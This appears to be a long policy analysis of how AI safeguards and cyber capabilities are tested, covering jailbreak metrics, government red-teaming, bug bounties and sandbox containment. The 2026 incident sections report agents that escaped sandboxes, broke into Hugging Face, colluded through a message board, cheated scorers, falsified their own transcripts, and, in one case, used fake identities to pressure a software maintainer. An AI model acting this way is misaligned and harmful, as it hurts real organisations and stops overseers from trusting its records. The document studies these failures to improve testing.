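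That is real progress, though a determined group can spend seven hours on an attack. The progress is also uneven. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. AISI found that it was often much easier to get answers to requests unrelated to biology, and that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A single figure for a model can therefore mislead unless the testers state which kind of request it applies to.

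Automation makes the number of human hours needed to find a jailbreak harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the work, human hours are only part of the effort, so testers should also report the computing power they used and the number of requests they sent.

#### Usefulness of the output

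A model may agree to a harmful request and then write nonsense. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. Testers can check this by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a version with few safeguards. For example, if the version with few safeguards solves 60 out of 100 tasks and the jailbroken model solves 15, the jailbroken model has lost three-quarters of its ability on those tasks.

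AISI's universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

#### Time to detection

An attacker usually fails many times before he succeeds, and each failure may alert the provider. Testers can count how many alerts they cause and measure how long the provider takes to act on them. If the provider closes an account after 20 flagged attempts, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, one account gives the attacker only about a 2% chance of succeeding. He would need 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. How well bans work depends on how easily he can open new accounts, so testers should measure that too.

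This test is realistic only if the staff who review accounts don't know which ones belong to testers. Otherwise the staff may react faster than usual, or leave the testers alone because they know the testers are harmless.

#### Harmless requests wrongly refused

A model that refused every request would score very well on all the measures described so far. OpenAI wrote that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

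Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but probably not to prevent offensive poems.

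In cybersecurity, safeguards hinder security staff in particular, because they need many of the same skills as attackers. For example, a defender may write a small program that exploits a flaw to check whether the flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards, but 92% with the settings that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

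If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate *p* is about 1%. For *n* failed attempts, the bound is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

Even if the upper bound on the success rate is 1%, an attacker can still succeed by making many attempts. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. The tester then has a 74% chance of seeing no successes in her 300 attempts (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The most likely outcome is therefore that the tester sees no successes and the attacker then succeeds. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

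Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from his failures. A real attacker notices which requests came closest to working and starts from there. Suppose his chance is 0.1% on the first attempt and he learns enough from each failure to multiply it by 1.01. He then reaches a 63% chance of success after about 240 attempts instead of 1,000. Even slow learning can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, although the 1% growth rate is invented and an attacker who gets stuck may learn nothing for weeks.

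A tester can make the opposite mistake by counting near-copies as separate attempts. If her 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, and the wording hardly matters, she effectively has ten observations, and the upper bound is about 26%.

One remedy is to let attackers adapt, and to report how often they succeed at each level of effort. OpenAI does part of this with automated attackers that change their strategy in response to the model's answers. For each number of attempts, it counts the model as successful only if the model withstands all of them. This is closer to what a real attacker does, though people may still think of attacks that the automated attackers don't try.

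Measures based on the number of attempts an attacker needs don't account well for attackers sharing jailbreaks. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can copy it and will probably succeed on the first try. Security then depends on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the flaw.

### The government tests of 2025

#### OpenAI

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations and have OpenAI turn off individual safeguards. The two teams met roughly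 once a week. After AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI attacked it again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some classifiers. It also closed gaps that could have let harmful content through unchecked. OpenAI did not publish how many hours AISI spent testing, but said its wider testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns.

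By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of alerts. OpenAI infers that it would probably spot and ban a real attacker before they finished. This is plausible, but the tests didn't show it directly, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. OpenAI also didn't publish how many alerts there were or how soon they came.

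CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over another person's ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on the user's behalf. It found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time and would have let the attacker impersonate the user on other websites. This change in CAISI's assessment is a good argument against grading a finding too early. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

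#### Anthropic

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes received several versions of the classifiers before release, along with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether changing an attack had brought it closer to succeeding. The teams were in contact daily at critical stages.

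The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also credits the work with security improvements at both companies. This is good evidence that the tests found real flaws and that the companies acted on them, but weaker evidence of how secure the products became, because neither company published how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes.

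By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

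These partnerships are voluntary, so a company can leave an institute out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected American organisations, and not AISI, could use Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI could still find flaws after the release, but Anthropic would then have to fix them in a product that customers already had.

### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

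Astra's safeguards went through several kinds of test before its release in September 2026. The table compares its results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cyber prompts refused (model alone) | OpenAI | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial prompts on severe biological risks refused (model alone) | OpenAI | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmful biology requests refused (with safeguards) | SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
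| Harmless biology requests allowed (with safeguards) | SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |

In SecureBio's tests, the share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, but wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio counted a request as refused if the safeguards blocked it or if a panel of AI models judged that the answer had no real substance. The remaining 17.1% aren't all equally worrying, since SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that answers can vary a lot in risk.

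OpenAI's 98.2% and SecureBio's 82.9% aren't directly comparable, because the testers used different requests and defined refusal differently. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would get a more favorable impression of the safeguards, which is a good reason to have an outsider choose the requests.

OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations look for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary customers, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the tasks well. For cyberattacks, the testers measured this ability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws.

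None of the four found a jailbreak that met these criteria. This is encouraging, since AISI had broken every system it tested up to the end of 2025. But when OpenAI published the result, it didn't name the testers or say how many hours they spent, and a hundred hours without success would be much weaker evidence than 5,000. The result also doesn't rule out lesser jailbreaks that could help a criminal with one step of an attack.

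OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about eight days on a thousand such chips. The search could also draw on the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, so a criminal would probably find it harder to discover the same flaws. Still, the outside testers either missed these flaws or didn't consider them serious enough to report.

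OpenAI says it mainly strengthened the filters and monitoring for GPT-5.6, partly in response to jailbreaks that its automated testing had found. For Astra, it concentrated on the model's own refusals and on detecting misuse that spans several conversations. It is hard to tell how much of this work resulted from outside testing.

Other researchers have had more success with other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them helped test four frontier models by combining simple, public methods. Two of the models turned out to have dozens or more universal jailbreaks. Narrow jailbreaks can also have large consequences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged one for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

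### Commissioned tests and bug bounties

Some providers also offer bug bounties for jailbreaks, as software companies have long done for flaws in their products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI think the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help deal with jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

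Bounties and commissioned tests tend to find different flaws. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams find complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot. An expert team can also examine the safeguards from the inside and work with the provider's engineers for months. A bounty is better at finding unusual attacks that no expert would have tried, and it can continue after release, when the experts may have moved on to the next model.

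When testers find no way around the safeguards, the result is easier to interpret if the test was commissioned than if it was a bounty. A provider that commissions a team for 400 hours knows how much effort the safeguards withstood, whereas an unclaimed bounty doesn't show how many people tried or how skilled they were. Still, if nobody claims a €20,000 reward for a universal jailbreak, finding one may well cost more than that, provided that capable people knew about the offer and found its terms acceptable.

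Many researchers probably don't find the terms for reporting jailbreaks acceptable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers had to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings for grading by criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's terms barred them from revealing jailbreaks without its permission, even ones it had already fixed. The terms also left it unclear whether researchers could warn a competitor whose model was vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

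Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak helps criminals until the provider fixes it. Permanent silence about a flaw that no longer exists is harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a general description could still help attackers if the provider has fixed only one variant of the flaw.

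Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so people who do this work for a living have less reason to take part.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google argues that such flaws need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google would still benefit from hearing about model flaws, even though they can be harder to fix than a typical software bug. SpaceXAI instead provides an email address for reporting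 problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A bounty is better used to supplement the outside evaluation that the Code requires. It probably can't replace that evaluation, since the provider must ensure that its evaluators are qualified and give them adequate access, time and resources. A provider could commission experts to test the safeguards before release, then offer a standing reward to anyone who finds a flaw they missed. It could publish the grading criteria and promise not to ban or sue participants who follow the rules.

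## Testing cyberattack capabilities and containing the tests

Tests of cyberattack capability measure how much an attacker could do with forbidden help from a model, so testers usually have the provider switch off the filters that would block it. Safeguard tests, by contrast, measure how hard that help is to get.

Switching off the filters makes the test dangerous. Several times in 2026, models that were meant to attack practice targets broke into real organisations' systems.

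### Single tasks

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's report on an Anthropic model announced in April 2026.

The basic test is a capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read the flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks include attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

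No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points separating the two models, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.5 was better.

A score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder tasks and 2.5 million for the easier ones. AISI and the testing company Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets like these to see what recent models can do. A tester who stops the model early to save money will underestimate it, and a criminal with more money may let it run longer.

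### A network to cross in 32 steps

A model may be able to solve single tasks but not combine them into an attack, which can involve dozens of steps on many machines. To test whether models can combine them, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must cross from one end to the other.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so it can also compare models that don't finish.

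In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

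#### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts don't mean that the model succeeds 30% of the time. A true success rate *p* fits the result reasonably well if the observed 0.3 is within 1.96 standard errors of it:

|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

Solving this for *p* gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap a lot, so the newer checkpoint may be no better on this range. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to distinguish fairly reliably between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

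The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one couldn't, so the improvement is more likely to be real. Testers should publish the number of steps completed as well as whether the model passed, because the step count gives more information.

Ten attempts are enough for some purposes, since a single success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack. Even the lower end of the interval, 11% per attempt, isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who makes ten independent attempts at that rate has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

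#### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends it, it lacks common defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once given access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

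The ranges have also become so easy that they can't rank the best models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's tests. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. These should be more useful for assessing the Code's risk of cyber offence, since a provider needs to know whether its model could break into the network of a hospital that has a security team.

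### Models that cheat

A model can also reach the flag in a way the tester didn't intend. AISI counts it as cheating if the model reaches the flag, or tries to, by doing something forbidden or outside the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

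Cheating makes scores hard to interpret. If a model finds the flag in a log file that the tester forgot to delete, it hasn't shown that it can break encryption. A tester who only counts flags will miss this, so somebody has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did and wrote during the test. Cheating also shows that a model may ignore the limits of its task, which matters much more when the test computer can reach the internet.

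### How testers contain a model

Testers normally run a model's actions in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep them from affecting anything else. The Code requires outside evaluators to have suitable security protocols but doesn't name a standard. When the provider supplies the model and an outsider supplies the sandbox, it makes sense for each to be responsible for the security controls it can operate.

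| Control | What it should prevent | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines | Damage to the tester's other systems | The tester |
| Blocked internet access | Attacks on outsiders | The tester, with the provider's approval for any exception |
| Correct target list | Attacks on the wrong system | The tester, after a check by the provider |
| Live monitoring | Out-of-scope actions that continue unnoticed | The tester for the machines, the provider for requests to the model |
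| Stop procedure | Delay in ending the test and warning victims | Both, since either should be able to stop it |

This division works when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the provider can monitor requests and cut off the model, while the tester can shut down the machines the model is attacking. If the tester has its own copy of the weights, the provider can do neither, and the tester is responsible for all of the containment.

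Complete isolation is difficult because a model may need to get software during the test, and each service it can reach is a possible way out. Even a sealed sandbox can contain information that identifies the testers. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent (a model that acts on its own with software tools) in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

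A company name invented for a test may belong to a real company. Testers should check every name and address on the target list before the test and block the real ones, so that a mistake in the instructions doesn't cause a real attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI supplied both the models and the sandbox, so no outside tester shared responsibility for containment. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

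The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal server. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into part of its production infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

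The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be completed in the intended way, though its creators did not mean to include impossible ones. Agents given one of these tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they treated Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about how it worked. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts for whether they had used the right flaw, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

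OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In May, agents in training began using the software server to leave each other messages. By the end of the month, an internal team had noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call team advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it had found.
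- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The next day, agents found another way to use the server to communicate, and others reached the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents at the time. So OpenAI had monitoring, but no rule that forced it to stop a test when the monitoring found something. A rule such as "any unapproved internet access stops the test until somebody explains it" could have stopped these tests in May.

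Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its research systems, where agents had by then taken control of more infrastructure. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

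OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the ChatGPT software and instructions. OpenAI produced these results itself, after the incident, but they suggest that testers can add some protection without distorting the test. Testers have to switch off filters that block all hacking in order to measure hacking skill, but they can still run a monitor that intervenes only when the model leaves the agreed targets, because that wouldn't lower its score on the intended task.

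### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help check its technical findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

#### Scope

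The two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, they also examined whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the messages in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators' scope also did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repetition, or finding out how training had produced the behaviour.

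#### Evidence

The first visit was planned for two days, and the researchers started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with search terms. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

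To check whether their collection of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check that other investigators could copy, because it doesn't rely on the company's word that it has handed everything over.

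#### Findings

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified at least part of the record of its actions. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. Transcripts are a tester's main evidence of what happened, so the finding also affects ordinary evaluations. Testers should keep a second record somewhere the model can't reach.

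#### Limits

The investigators did most of their reading with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading and made malicious actions sound more innocent than they were. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would have provided a useful comparison, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

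They couldn't run the internal research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave if, for example, its task were possible. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than a hundred. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

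The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but rather weak evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop them. To understand that failure, readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators hadn't seen before publication. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR wants, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months.

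A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is reasonable for serious incidents, since an airline doesn't choose which days crash investigators may examine, and an AI company probably shouldn't either. But METR and Redwood got access within about ten days of OpenAI's discovery, while the company was still investigating, and a formal inquiry might well have started later.

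### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

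Irregular had a similar failure while running capture-the-flag tests on OpenAI's models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), it had misconfigured the environment and they could reach the internet. In one test, the target's invented name was also the address of a real website. The model broke into the site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it.

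Here the model seems to have done what the tester asked, since it had good reason to think the website was part of the exercise. Two ordinary mistakes caused the damage, and correcting either would have prevented it. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, paused the evaluations and arranged for the affected parties to be told. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but was still checking.

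Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment. The cases involving Meta and Google also came from tests that Irregular ran. One specialist may test models for much of the industry, so a single configuration error can affect several providers. A provider that hires such a firm should ask to see how it isolates its tests, even if the firm has worked for all the provider's competitors.

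### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. The providers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on two cyber ranges.

In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

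Both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about 21% of them. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The team found the problem through general network monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. OpenAI says it learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August, six days later. That is a long time if the same model is running in other tests, so providers and testers should agree on a much shorter deadline for a first warning.

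In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack and some it wasn't, but didn't explain how it could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets after AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters, which is a fair criticism of the test's design. But security expert Bruce Schneier, who could read some of the prompts because AISI had published them, considered the model's actions definitely beyond its assignment, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both can be right, because AISI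 should have expected some out-of-scope activity, but a model that responds to a hard exercise by deceiving a volunteer still has a serious problem. What the model understood is less clear, because AISI couldn't tell when, or to what extent, the model believed that the people were real.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

Testers can study this behaviour without risking harm to anyone by simulating everything, including the targets outside the model's assignment. In September 2026, AISI reported on a test of this kind that measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked to. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the victims will later install.

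With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which states that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's statement summarises many of the company's own tests, while AISI's figures cover one kind of attack in one setting. Astra may behave better in most situations but worse in this one. It may also be better at completing attacks that Sol would have started but not finished. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by reporting attempted as well as completed attacks.

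A provider deciding whether to release Astra should give AISI's finding a lot of weight, because a rare attack can do serious harm even when the average is low. The finding can't be used to predict how often customers would see such attacks, since they would use the model with its filters on. A model may also be more careful or more reckless if it detects that the whole network is fake.

### What testers and providers changed

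AISI now wants testers to justify internet access for each evaluation rather than have it by default. After the incident, it began building controls that limit which addresses a model can reach, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. It also added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and began searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still discussing the review's scope in August. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project.

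OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and removed the software server from the affected research environment. It initially blocked all outgoing network access there, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In the longer term, it plans to monitor agents' reasoning automatically and handle incidents more centrally. For tests by outsiders, it said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations and how it agrees on their scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident warnings. These are sensible subjects for a contract, which should also state who warns the victims.

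Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since resumed the external evaluations. A halt makes sense while nobody knows whether the sandboxes are safe, but it interrupts the outside testing that the Code relies on. The Code has no exemption for a provider that has suspended such tests, so unless one of the two exemptions applies, the provider has to wait for outsiders to evaluate the model's offensive cyber capabilities before releasing it.

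Stricter containment may also make a model look less capable than it is. A model in a sealed sandbox can't download a new tool halfway through an attack, as a real attacker could. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the tools the model is likely to need into the sandbox beforehand, or by having a person approve each download. An evaluator with only a few days before a release may not have time for either.

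## Reviewing the protection of model weights

A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters, monitoring or account bans. In this respect, a stolen model is like one that anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls safeguards on downloadable models "effectively meaningless".

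A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that further training can weaken them without making the model worse at its tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the safeguard most likely to survive a theft, since the thief would have to find that material and train the model on it.

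Stealing a model's weights also saves the thief nearly all of the model's cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Naming the attacker

A reviewer can't judge whether model weights are protected well enough without knowing which attackers the protections are meant to stop. Measure 6.1 of the Code therefore requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies these attackers. They must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the signatory should expect, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

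The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines non-state external threats as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

This definition closely matches the third of RAND's five categories of attacker. RAND pairs each category with a security level and lists the measures that experts considered the minimum for stopping attackers in that category.

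| Attackers | Size of the operation | Level | Testing that the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Internal reviews |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | External reviews, bug bounties |
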